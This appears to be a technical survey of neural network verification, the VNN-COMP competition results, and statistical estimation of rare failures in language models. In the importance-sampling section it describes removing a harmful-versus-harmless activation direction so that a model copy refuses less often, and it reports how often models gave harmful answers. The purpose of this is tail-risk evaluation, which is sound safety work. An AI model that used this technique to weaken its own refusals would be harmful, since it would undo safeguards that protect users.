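A limit of 0.4 is false for the example network, so no bound can prove it. A single run at $x = 0.5$ disproves it, because the output there is 0.5. Verifiers look for such inputs with attacks that researchers developed to fool image classifiers. The usual one, projected gradient descent, starts with a random input from the covered set, repeatedly moves it in the direction that worsens the output, and moves it back into the set whenever it leaves.

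Starting from $x = 0.2$, the search reaches 0.5 in three steps of 0.1. From a negative $x$ it doesn't move, because the output is flat there. Half of all starting points fail this way, but the chance that twenty random starts all fail is only about one in a million.

The search for a counterexample takes little compute, so α,β-CROWN runs it first. In the experiments of *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (2026), on image classifiers with 14 to 32 million parameters, this search settled every unsafe case before branching began. Verifiers therefore spend most of their time on properties that are true or whose counterexamples are hard to find.

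### Where convex relaxations stop

Relaxing several units together can make splitting unnecessary. In the example, $a - b \le 0.5$ holds for every $x$, although neither triangle implies it. Adding this inequality proves $y \le 0.5$, since $y = (a - b) - b$ and $b \ge 0$. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that relaxations of several units together can be exact for every piecewise linear function of one input, if a suitable network with one hidden layer computes the function.

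With more inputs and layers, even the best such relaxation can fail. Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, consider a network with two inputs between $-1$ and 1 and the units

$$p = \max(0,\, -x_1 - 1.5x_2 - 0.5), \qquad q = \max(0,\, -x_1 + 1.5x_2 - 0.5).$$

A second layer outputs $|p - 1| + |q - 1|$. One corner of the input square gives $p = 2$ and $q = 0$, and another gives $p = 0$ and $q = 2$. A convex region that contains both points also contains their midpoint, $p = q = 1$, where the output would be 0. No input produces that point, and the real output never falls below 1. A verifier that relaxes one layer at a time therefore cannot prove that the output stays above 0.5, however much computation it uses on each layer. Multiplying the last layer's weights by 1,000 makes the error 1,000 times as large.

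Mao and colleagues extend the result to relaxations that cover any fixed number of layers together, and to networks with smooth units. Unlike the NP-hardness results, the result doesn't depend on P differing from NP. It applies only to convex relaxations, and a verifier can get around it by splitting the inputs. In this network, a single split at $x_2 = 0$ raises the lower bound from 0 to two thirds, which proves that the output stays above 0.5. Mao and colleagues show that adding ReLU units can also make the relaxation exact without changing the network's function.

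### Training networks that are easier to verify

The difficulty of a proof depends on the weights as well as the function they compute. On the range from $-1$ to 1, the example's output is also equal to

$$\max\bigl(0,\; 0.5 - \max(0,\, x - 0.5) - \max(0,\, 0.5 - x)\bigr).$$

Each inner unit is at least zero, so interval bounds give a maximum of exactly 0.5 in one pass, without any splitting.

Certified training looks for such weights automatically. Ordinary training reduces a loss, a measure of the network's errors, on the training examples. Adversarial training reduces the loss at the worst input that an attack finds near each example, but the attack may miss the true worst case. Certified training uses a verifier's bounds to compute an upper bound on the worst-case loss near each example, and reduces that instead. This pushes the weights towards values for which the verifier's bounds are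 tight and the property holds.

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, find it surprising that interval bounds currently give the best results, although they are among the loosest. Training on them from the start is unstable, so developers begin with a tiny distance $\epsilon$ around each example and increase it gradually. They also mix in an ordinary loss:

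$$\kappa \times \text{loss on the example} \;+\; (1 - \kappa) \times \text{loss from the bounds}.$$

Some newer methods replace the ordinary loss with the adversarial one. Another, SABR, computes interval bounds only for a smaller box around an input that the attack found. These bounds work well enough for training, but they don't prove the property because they don't cover all of $X$. After training, a complete verifier checks the network over all of $X$.

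According to Kaulen and colleagues, networks from certified training are generally far less accurate on unaltered inputs than ordinary networks. Settings such as $\kappa$ control how much accuracy a developer gives up for provable robustness, so comparing methods at one setting each can mislead. Kaulen and colleagues tuned each method across the whole range. They found that recent progress was smaller than earlier papers had suggested, especially for larger distances, and that no method was best throughout. SABR did better where ordinary accuracy mattered most, and a method called MTL-IBP gave stronger guarantees. Certified training doesn't help an outside auditor, who has to verify the network as it is.

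### Proofs that a small program can check

Verifiers are large programs, and some have declared unsafe networks safe. To test for this, *SoundnessBench* trained 26 small networks with 206 planted counterexamples. Each network gives the wrong answer by a slight margin at the planted inputs and resists attacks everywhere else. Attacks with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each failed to find the planted inputs that remained in the test set.

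Three established verifiers wrongly reported that some of these networks were safe. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, made the same mistake because they computed bounds with the same library. The library mishandled layers that average neighbouring values unless each averaging window started where the previous one ended. Its developers have since fixed the error. Agreement between verifiers that share code is therefore weak evidence that their result is correct. The third, a 2023 version of Marabou, failed for an unknown reason, though its developers suspect its connection to an outside optimisation program.

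A false "violated" is easy to catch by running the network on the reported counterexample. To make "holds" checkable too, a verifier can record its reasoning as a tree of case splits. In the example with a limit of 0.6, the tree has one split and two leaves. The leaf for negative $x$ needs only $a = 0$ and $b \ge 0$, which give $y \le 0$. For the other leaf, the proof lists which inequalities to add:

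$$b \ge 0, \qquad b \ge x - 0.5 \qquad \Longrightarrow \qquad 2b \ge x - 0.5.$$

Since $a = x$ in this leaf, $y = x - 2b$ is at most 0.5, so an output above 0.6 would require $0.6 < 0.5$. Farkas' lemma guarantees that whenever a system of linear inequalities has no solution, some weighted sum of them gives an obvious contradiction like this one. The proof therefore has to store only the weights.

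It takes an optimisation program to find the weights, but a checker can confirm them with a few multiplications and additions. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the time for this check grows linearly with the length of the data, even when the checker uses exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. The checker must also confirm that each split covers both states of a unit and that every range the verifier derived is justified. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier chose its splits.

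The whole tree can still be enormous, since it has a leaf for every branch the verifier closed. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), Isac, Refaeli and colleagues shorten proofs by tracing which intermediate results each leaf uses and deleting the rest. Their best method cut the average proof size by 37 to 82 percent, depending on the benchmark, and made verification 7 to 20 percent slower. Verifiers that record proofs also have to switch off shortcuts that their proof format doesn't support, according to *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025).

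One such shortcut is to verify a smaller network in place of the original. For example, in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification*, Ladner and Althoff (2023) merge units whose outputs are nearly constant over the covered inputs and add an interval wide enough to contain the resulting error. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production* makes this kind of shortcut checkable by splitting the proof into one part showing that the smaller network is safe and another showing that its possible outputs include all those of the original.

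The checker can have bugs too, but it is simple enough that people can prove much of it correct. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) wrote a checker for Marabou's proofs in a language that also supports proofs about programs. They proved that it applies Farkas' lemma correctly and that the case splits leave no gaps, but they had not yet proved the complete program correct. On 90 properties of a robot-navigation network, their checker took 106 seconds on average, against 0.05 seconds for Marabou's ordinary checker. They attribute much of the difference to data structures chosen to make the proofs easier.

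Formally checked bounds can also prove fewer properties than the best verifiers do. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) checks bounds in Lean against a formal definition of the network. Of 30 properties tested on a digit classifier, the bounds checked in Lean proved 6, while an α-CROWN program outside Lean proved 13. George and colleagues treat an outside result as trusted only after Lean has replayed its bounds.

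*Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) directly verifies part of a verifier, VERAPAK, which divides the input space into regions and passes each to interchangeable routines that search for counterexamples or prove safety. The paper proves that the dividing part always finishes and keeps the regions in order, but an unsound routine plugged into it could still report that an unsafe region is safe.

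## What verifiers prove in competition

Every year since 2020, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers on shared problems. Developers submit their tools, and the organisers run them on rented machines of equal cost. The results are the best available evidence of how much bounding and case-splitting can prove about real networks within a few minutes.

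### Rules

Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 competition had 3,373 instances in 24 benchmarks in its regular track, and 245 more instances in an extended track. Under the rules, the time limits in a benchmark should add up to at most six hours, so a benchmark with many instances leaves little time for each. Tools had 20 seconds for each of 1,080 instances about sentence classifiers, but about 20 minutes for each of 18 instances about a large image classifier.

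A tool gains 10 points for a correct "holds" or "violated", loses 150 for a wrong answer, and gets nothing for "unknown" or for running out of time. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if more than 15 in 16 guesses are right. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100. A tool with a negative total on a benchmark scores zero there, so further mistakes on that benchmark don't lower its score.

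For most instances, nobody knows the right answer in advance. A tool that reports a violation has to supply a counterexample, and the organisers run the network on it to check that it violates the property, allowing only for tiny rounding errors in the output. They have no such check for an answer of "holds", and count it as wrong only if another tool finds a valid counterexample, so the true number of false proofs may be higher than the recorded number.

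### Results

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 regular instances (94 percent), proving 1,982 specifications and refuting 1,182. It settled every instance on 13 of the 24 benchmarks.

Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108 instances, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers for it. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. PyRAT and NeuralSAT, which research groups have developed for years, settled 2,679 and 2,637.

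SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, runs an attack to look for counterexamples, then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and stops without an answer if neither settles the question. It does no case-splitting and ran on a machine without a graphics processor. It refuted 1,007 specifications, 85 percent as many as α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544, or 27 percent as many. Most counterexamples in the competition were therefore easy to find, while most proofs needed more than a single round of bounds.

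The results of α,β-CROWN on seven of the benchmarks give an idea of the range:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Refuted | Not settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor control (LSNC-ReLU) | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
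| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9–1.7 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classification (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 has about 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers, yet α,β-CROWN settled all of the VGG-16 instances and only 62 percent of the transformer ones. Some of the VGG-16 specifications allow only one pixel to change, which probably leaves most units stable. The transformers are small, with two or three layers and an accuracy of about 60 percent on ordinary images, but their attention layers contain several kinds of non-linear operation, each of which needs its own bounds. A language model with seven billion parameters is about 100,000 times as large as these transformers.

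### What the specifications cover

The ACAS Xu networks advise pilots how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Four safety rules apply to all 45 networks and six more apply to one network each, which makes 186 instances to verify. One rule, for example, forbids the advice "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. When researchers first tried to verify these rules, some runs took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all the instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance, despite the enormous enumeration bound. They found that the network breaks the rule in 47 instances.

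These rules cover large regions of the input space. The quadrotor benchmark is similarly broad. Verifiers check whether a controller keeps a simulated aircraft stable across a range of states. In other benchmarks, they check whether a network's predictions for a power grid stay close to physical limits, or whether a database index gives positions within a stated error.

Many of the image benchmarks instead test local robustness, and the changes they allow can be very small. In a benchmark about indoor robots, the camera moves by around a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree, far less than a robot's camera shakes. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 specifications in this benchmark.

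The safeNLP benchmark concerns chatbots that must recognise when a user asks whether they are human, or asks for medical advice. Its designers took sentences from these categories, reworded each one in many ways, and used a language model to turn every version into a list of 30 numbers. The specification requires a small classifier to give the same answer everywhere in the smallest box that contains all versions of a sentence. This specification was false in 662 of 1,080 cases. A counterexample is a list of numbers, and there may be no sentence that produces it. A proof covers only rewordings whose numbers fall in the box, and it doesn't cover the language model that produces those numbers.

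α,β-CROWN answered 94 percent of the questions, but for 37 percent of those it found that the specification fails, so a high solve rate doesn't mean that the networks are safe.

### Wrong answers

Agate, an early-stage tool by a single developer, gave 955 wrong answers, far more than any other tool. Its developer attributes the invalid counterexamples among them to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared them for submission. On safeNLP, the organisers rejected 661 of Agate's answers, while the best tools found 662 real violations. Agate probably recognised most of these cases correctly but reported the wrong input, an error that is easy to catch.

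NeuralSAT gave 94 wrong answers and nnenum, another research tool, gave 58, mostly on safeNLP. The published counts combine false proofs with missing or invalid counterexamples, so they don't show how many unsafe networks these tools declared safe. α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a version of SoundnessBench, the test set with planted counterexamples.

In the most suspicious result, a tool called ACT reported "holds" for all 200 vision transformer instances, taking about a second for each, and received full points. α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of them, taking up to 100 seconds for each. No tool found a counterexample, but the benchmark's designers had already removed nearly all instances for which an attack with 1,000 random starts could find one. They warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers.

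An error seems a more likely explanation for ACT's transformer results than a much better method. On the CIFAR-100 networks, ACT proved only 35 specifications, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and it gave wrong answers on seven of the eight unsafe instances in a benchmark about distorted handwritten digits. Another verifier has also had an error on transformers before. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) report in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* that the developers of α,β-CROWN discovered an error in the version of Marabou entered that year. On the vision transformers, an outside optimisation program that Marabou relied on could report that no counterexample existed when there was one.

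Scoring can also count false proofs as correct even when other tools have refuted them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) credits α,β-CROWN with settling all 1,080 of that year's safeNLP instances, 433 as safe and 647 as unsafe. Yet the competition's main scoring also credits SobolBox with 795 correct proofs on the same instances. At least 362 of these must be false if α,β-CROWN's counterexamples are real. SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples, and its developer describes its "holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound.

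A second scoring of the 2025 results accepted counterexamples that missed the limit by up to a millionth. Across the regular track, this raised SobolBox's wrong answers from 55 to 437. NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University, had come first on CIFAR-100 with 190 proofs out of 200, but 19 of them now counted as wrong and its score fell to zero. On large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees.

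The organisers eventually want verifiers to submit a checkable proof with every "holds" result. That would settle cases like ACT's without anyone having to find a counterexample.

### Progress since 2025

α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 instances in the regular track in 2025 and 3,164 in 2026. Most of this increase comes from the track growing from 16 benchmarks to 24. Only benchmarks that appeared in both years allow a fair comparison, and even for those the organisers seem to have drawn new instances, because the numbers of safe and unsafe cases differ between years.

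| Benchmark | Instances | Settled in 2025 | Settled in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 200 | 129 | 160 |
| TinyImageNet | 200 | 175 | 177 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 125 | 123 |
| Object detection (YOLO) | 72 | 61 | 66 |
| Power grid (ml4acopf) | 69 | 63 | 68 |

The gain on CIFAR-100 is too large to be explained by the new draw. The other differences are small enough to be chance, and there was no progress on the vision transformers. α,β-CROWN had already settled every instance in ACAS Xu and safeNLP in 2025, so these two benchmarks can no longer show whether the best tools are improving.

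### What remains hard

Of the 208 instances for which α,β-CROWN gave no answer in 2026, 200 concern image classifiers. Certified training doesn't remove this difficulty. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers with MTL-IBP, one of the leading certified training methods. For each network and each of 10,000 test images, α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds to decide whether the network was robust at that image. It ran out of time in 2,994 of the 60,000 cases.

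The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the label. Kaulen trained a standard and a wider version of one network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The allowed changes could shift each pixel value by up to 2/255 of its full range.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
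|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| Wider | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |

The wider network is more accurate on unaltered images and appears less robust, but there were enough timeouts that it could be the more robust of the two. A misclassified image is itself a counterexample, so the timeouts occurred only on images that the network classifies correctly, and it may be robust at all, some or none of them. The wider network's true robust accuracy therefore lies between 60.28 and 74.61 percent, and the standard network's between 66.04 and 72.62 percent. Kaulen concludes that verification is becoming a bottleneck for certified training, because better networks are of limited use if nobody can establish their guarantees.

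Giving the verifier more time per question would narrow these ranges, but allowing larger changes to the images lowers accuracy. With changes of up to 8/255, the standard network classified only 57.19 percent of unaltered images correctly, and its certified accuracy was 35.49 percent. Timeouts fell to 1.34 percent, so most of that loss comes from the network rather than the verifier.

### High solve rates and hard problems

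A solve rate of 94 percent is consistent with the hardness theorems, which concern the worst case as networks grow. The competition tests particular networks of fixed size, many of them small or with few unstable units.

One benchmark, SAT ReLU, uses the kind of network found in the hardness proofs. Its designer generated 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, and encoded each as a network with one hidden layer. α,β-CROWN and three other tools settled all of them, given about 100 seconds for each. But the formulas have at most 100 variables, and 3-SAT solvers have long handled random formulas of that size easily. Nobody expects a verifier to settle a formula that encodes factoring a large number, which has many more variables and far less helpful structure.

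Another benchmark uses a program called Relusplitter to make networks harder to verify without changing what they compute. The program rewrites a network so that stable units become unstable. Of 120 instances, some with original networks and some with rewritten ones, α,β-CROWN settled all, PyRAT settled 94 and SuperSimple settled 52. A verifier that does well on trained networks may therefore do much worse on equivalent networks that someone has rewritten to obstruct it.

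The solve rate also depends heavily on how the instances are chosen. For the competition, Kaulen chose 60 questions about the six certified-training networks, taking six out of every ten from those on which α,β-CROWN had needed more than 100 seconds or had timed out. The tool settled 63 percent of these, compared with 95 percent of all 60,000 questions. The CIFAR-100 benchmark also leaves out images for which plain CROWN bounds were enough, which makes it harder.

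Other choices make the competition easier. A benchmark enters the regular track only if at least half of the participating teams vote for it, and teams have little reason to vote for networks that their tools cannot load. α,β-CROWN's developers proposed or co-proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks. Teams may also tune their tools to each benchmark, and an engineer with a new network cannot directly copy those settings. The transformer benchmark's designers reduced the number of layers and attention heads and replaced one standard operation, because ordinary vision transformers would have been too difficult.

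The 94 percent figure therefore does not estimate the chance that a verifier will settle a question about a network someone wants to deploy. That chance may well be higher for a controller with a few inputs and a numerical limit, as the complete results on ACAS Xu suggest. The competition provides no evidence that current verifiers could settle any question about a large transformer.

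## Estimating rare failures by sampling

Sampling only requires testing the model on random inputs, so it works on networks far too large for any verifier. It cannot prove that every covered input satisfies the property, but it can bound the violation rate with a stated confidence. The number of tests needed depends on how low the bound has to be.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a tester draws $n$ inputs independently from a stated distribution, and the system passes on all of them. If its violation rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$, so a high rate would make a clean record unlikely. The 95 percent bound is the rate at which the probability of a clean record falls to 5 percent:

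$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about $-3$.

| Clean tests | Bound on the violation rate | Failures a day within the bound, at a billion queries |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | $10^{-9}$ | 1 |

After ten thousand clean tests, a service with a billion queries a day could still fail 300,000 times daily without exceeding the resulting bound on the failure rate. A bound of $10^{-9}$ requires about three billion clean tests, which would take a thousand machines 35 days if each ran one test a second.

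The 95 percent describes the testing procedure. If the true failure rate is above the bound, fewer than one tester in twenty would see no failures. This differs from a 95 percent probability that the system meets the bound, which would also depend on how plausible such a low rate was before the tests. At 99.9 percent confidence the bound is $6.9/n$, so reaching the same bound takes only 2.3 times as many tests.

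A single failure among the $n$ tests raises the 95 percent bound from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. Developers who fix the failure need to draw new tests to get back to $3/n$. Rerunning the same tests is not enough, because they have adjusted the system to those inputs.

### Why the cost doesn't grow with the network

The bound depends only on $n$. Each run of a larger network takes more computation, but a bound of $10^{-9}$ requires three billion clean runs whether the system is a language model or a five-sensor valve controller. For the same reason, pollsters question about as many voters in a large country as in a small one.

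This may seem to contradict the #P-completeness of counting a network's failing inputs. The two results concern different kinds of error. Sampling controls additive error, the plain difference between the estimate and the true rate. By a standard result called Hoeffding's inequality,

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs are enough to put the observed failure rate within $\varepsilon$ of the true one with probability at least $1-\delta$. For an error of one percentage point and 95 percent confidence, that is 18,445 runs, whatever the network.

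An exact count must distinguish a failure rate of zero from a rate of $2^{-80}$. An estimate of zero is within one percentage point of both, so sampling can meet that error bound without showing whether the system ever fails.

Relative error is the estimation error divided by the true rate. To get within 10 percent of the true rate with 95 percent confidence, a tester has to observe about 384 failures, which takes about $384/p$ runs. That is 384 billion runs at a failure rate of $10^{-9}$, and about $5 \times 10^{26}$ runs if only one input in $2^{80}$ causes a failure. The number of runs can again be exponential because the failure rate itself can be exponentially small.

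### Low-probability estimation

Much of the recent work on rare failures in language models builds on *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), which defined the problem of low-probability estimation. The task is to estimate the probability that a model's output has a given yes-or-no property when inputs come from a precisely specified distribution, even if that probability is too small to estimate with a feasible number of samples. If a tester can run the model only $n$ times and the true probability is far below $1/n$, the observed rate is almost always zero, so the tester can't distinguish a probability of $10^{-10}$ from one of $10^{-20}$.

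Wu and Hilton tested methods for estimating how often a transformer ranks a particular token as the most likely to come next. They used models with one, two and four layers, and random inputs from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or unconnected English words. For comparison, they ran each model on $2^{32}$ inputs, about 4.3 billion, and chose tokens that ranked first with probability between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. They gave each estimation method the equivalent of 65,536 model runs, too few for plain sampling to find most of these events even once.

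"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects the estimate for oversampling them. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activations on ordinary inputs and estimates how often activations would differ enough from these to produce the rare output. The better extrapolation method splits each recorded activation into two parts, assumes the parts vary independently, and recombines parts from different inputs to turn $n$ recorded activations into $n^2$ artificial ones.

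Importance sampling did best in these experiments, and both approaches beat plain sampling.

### Importance sampling

Let $p(x)$ be the ordinary probability of $x$, and let $h(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is a failure and 0 otherwise. Importance sampling draws from another distribution, $q$, that makes failures common. It relies on the identity

$$\sum_x p(x)\,h(x) \;=\; \sum_x q(x)\,\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,h(x).$$

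The left side is the violation rate. The right side is an average over draws from $q$ in which each failure counts for $p(x)/q(x)$ instead of 1, so the estimate from $n$ draws is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose failures have a total probability of $10^{-4}$, and $q$ makes each of them 5,000 times as likely. Half of the draws from $q$ are then failures on average, and each is weighted by $1/5{,}000$, so the estimate averages $10^{-4}$, as it should. With 500 draws, the typical error is about 4.5 percent of the true value. Plain sampling with 500 draws has a 95 percent chance of finding no failures.

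Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) applied this to chatbots in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They fix the user's request and treat the answer as random, because a chatbot normally picks each token by chance and can refuse a request many times before it complies. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of 313 harmful requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, the model produced at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. Qwen2.5-7B had the same 1.6 percent rate under the first method but reached only 63.9 percent under the second, so testing a single answer per request would have missed the difference between the two models.

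Angell and colleagues use an altered copy of the model as $q$. They find a direction in the model's activations that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, and partly remove it in the copy, which makes the copy refuse less often. To keep the copy close to the original, they either let it write only the first few tokens of an answer or average its token probabilities with the original's. An automatic search picks the settings that should make the estimates vary least.

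The resulting estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples are enough to estimate harm probabilities near $10^{-4}$.

The evidence is better for probabilities around $10^{-3}$ than for rarer ones. At $10^{-4}$, a direct sample of 10,000 answers contains one harmful answer on average, so the reference value is itself a rough estimate. The comparison also excludes requests for which direct sampling found no harm. If the true probability is $10^{-5}$, about 90 percent of requests are excluded, and the rest have a reference value of at least $10^{-4}$, which is at least ten times too high. Some of the published estimates are much lower, down to $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for one request to the model Phi-4, and 10,000 samples are too few to check them.

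### When reweighting misleads

The identity holds only if $q$ gives some probability to every failure that can occur under $p$. Mixing the original model into the altered copy guarantees this, but a failure with a very small probability under $q$ is still unlikely to appear in 500 draws.

Suppose a chatbot fails in two ways. It gives instructions for fraud with probability $10^{-4}$, and the altered copy does so half the time. It also reveals private data with probability $10^{-3}$, but the altered copy does so with probability only $10^{-4}$. The true harm probability is 0.0011. In 95 percent of experiments with 500 draws from the altered copy, no private data leaks and the estimate is near 0.0001, eleven times too low. The draws also agree well with one another, so the tester sees no sign of the error. In most of the remaining experiments, one leak appears with a weight of 10 and raises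 the estimate to about 0.02, which is far too high. Although the estimates average to the correct value over many experiments, a tester usually runs only one experiment.

A stronger alteration produces more harmful answers but also makes the copy less like the original, so the importance weights vary more. Angell and colleagues found that this can make the estimates worse. Their method also requires access to the model's parameters, which outside auditors often lack.

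Errors by the judge matter more as failures become rarer. Angell and colleagues use a language model to decide which answers are harmful, and acknowledge that such judges can make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 10,000, a chatbot that never gives harmful answers appears to have a harm probability of $10^{-4}$. Reweighting cannot remove this error, because it estimates how often the judge flags answers, including those flagged wrongly.

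One way to reduce the mismatch is to move away from the original distribution in small steps. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) did this in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* to estimate how often a children's story model with about 8 million parameters produces text that is very hard to read. Some of the hardest texts repeated the syllable "ru" dozens of times. The researchers sampled from a series of distributions that favoured difficult text more and more strongly, then combined the results. With the same number of generated tokens as 4.2 million direct samples, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could.

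This method needs only the generated text, because the model's own probabilities cancel out of the weights. But it can converge slowly. Doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates for the rarest failures by nearly their full value, and Dorman and colleagues conclude that these estimates are probably right only to an order of magnitude.

### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It requires a score $s(x)$ that rises as an input gets closer to failure and reaches $\tau$ when the system fails. With intermediate levels $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = \tau$, and $L_0$ below every possible score,

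$$P\bigl(s(x) \ge \tau\bigr) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\bigl(s(x) \ge L_k \,\big|\, s(x) \ge L_{k-1}\bigr).$$

If each of nine factors is one tenth, the product is $10^{-9}$. The method estimates the factors one after another:

1. Draw a population of, say, 1,000 inputs and score them.
2. Set the next level so that the best 100 lie above it, and discard the rest.
3. Copy the survivors until there are 1,000 inputs again.
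4. Change each copy at random many times, undoing any change that takes it below the level. The changes must follow the original distribution, restricted to inputs above the level.
5. Repeat until the level reaches $\tau$, then multiply the fractions that survived.

If the random changes make the copies independent, nine rounds with 1,000 inputs give a typical relative error of about 28 percent. Even if each copy needs 100 changes per round, the estimate takes about a million runs, compared with billions for plain sampling.

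How well splitting works depends on the score. For the valve controller, the opening itself is a good score, since a reading that opens the valve to 0.85 may be close to one that opens it past 0.9. If the controller fails only on one secret combination of readings and every other input scores the same, splitting does no better than random guessing.

Webb and colleagues applied splitting to image classifiers in 2019. Text is harder because it has no equivalent of making a pixel slightly brighter. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, therefore change the model's last-layer activations instead of the text. They fit a distribution to activations recorded on ordinary inputs and score each activation by how far the rare token leads or trails its strongest competitor. The fitted distribution may be wrong in its tails, and some activations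 the method reaches may not correspond to any text.

### Scoring the estimates

Comparing estimators requires a way to score their errors. Squared error is unsuitable here because it would give an estimate of $10^{-6}$ a nearly perfect score when the true probability is $10^{-9}$. Wu and Hilton used a loss that depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate, but that loss is infinite when the estimate is zero. They therefore adjusted each method's outputs with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu point out that these probabilities would not be available in practice.

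Parulekar and Liu replace it with a loss that stays finite. For a true probability $q$ and an estimate $\hat q$, it is

$$B(q, \hat q) = \int_{q}^{\hat q} \frac{t - q}{(t + \varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\, dt,$$

where the small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. The exponent $\alpha$ sets the cost of underestimating. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate ten times too low costs about as much as one ten times too high. At $\alpha = 2$, it costs nearly five times as much. When they combine results for several events, they rescale the loss so that rarer events still count.

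The ranking of the methods depends on the choice of $\alpha$. On Wu and Hilton's models and inputs, splitting ranked first at $\alpha = 1.5$ for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the recombination method for the two-layer model. At $\alpha = 2$, the recombination method ranked first because it tends to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events. A regulator worried about missing catastrophes might reasonably prefer the recombination method, even though its estimates are less accurate overall.

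Importance sampling, which performed best in 2024, often found no triggering input for the rarest tokens and so gave an estimate of exactly zero. The adjustment had used the correct answers to replace those zeros with positive numbers, which probably explains part of importance sampling's earlier success.

The reference probabilities are also uncertain, because an event with a probability of $10^{-9}$ occurs only about four times in $2^{32}$ samples, which gives a typical error of 48 percent. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certification, and their largest model has four layers.

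### Estimation without sampling

Some probabilities are easy to estimate even though nobody can find an example of the event. Wu and Hilton mention SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a chosen output is infeasible, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the output as random gives an estimate of $2^{-256}$ for the probability of the chosen output, without any search.

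ARC pursues this idea for neural networks. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, estimate a network's average output from its weights. An MLP is a plain layered network, like the ReLU networks described earlier. If the sum inside a ReLU unit follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, we can calculate the unit's average output without running the network. It is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$.

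In later layers, the sums are only roughly normal and depend on one another. The method therefore tracks numbers called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order ones describe how pairs of units vary together, and higher orders describe departures from a normal distribution. The method approximates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer. Tracking higher orders takes more computation but gives smaller errors in wide enough networks.

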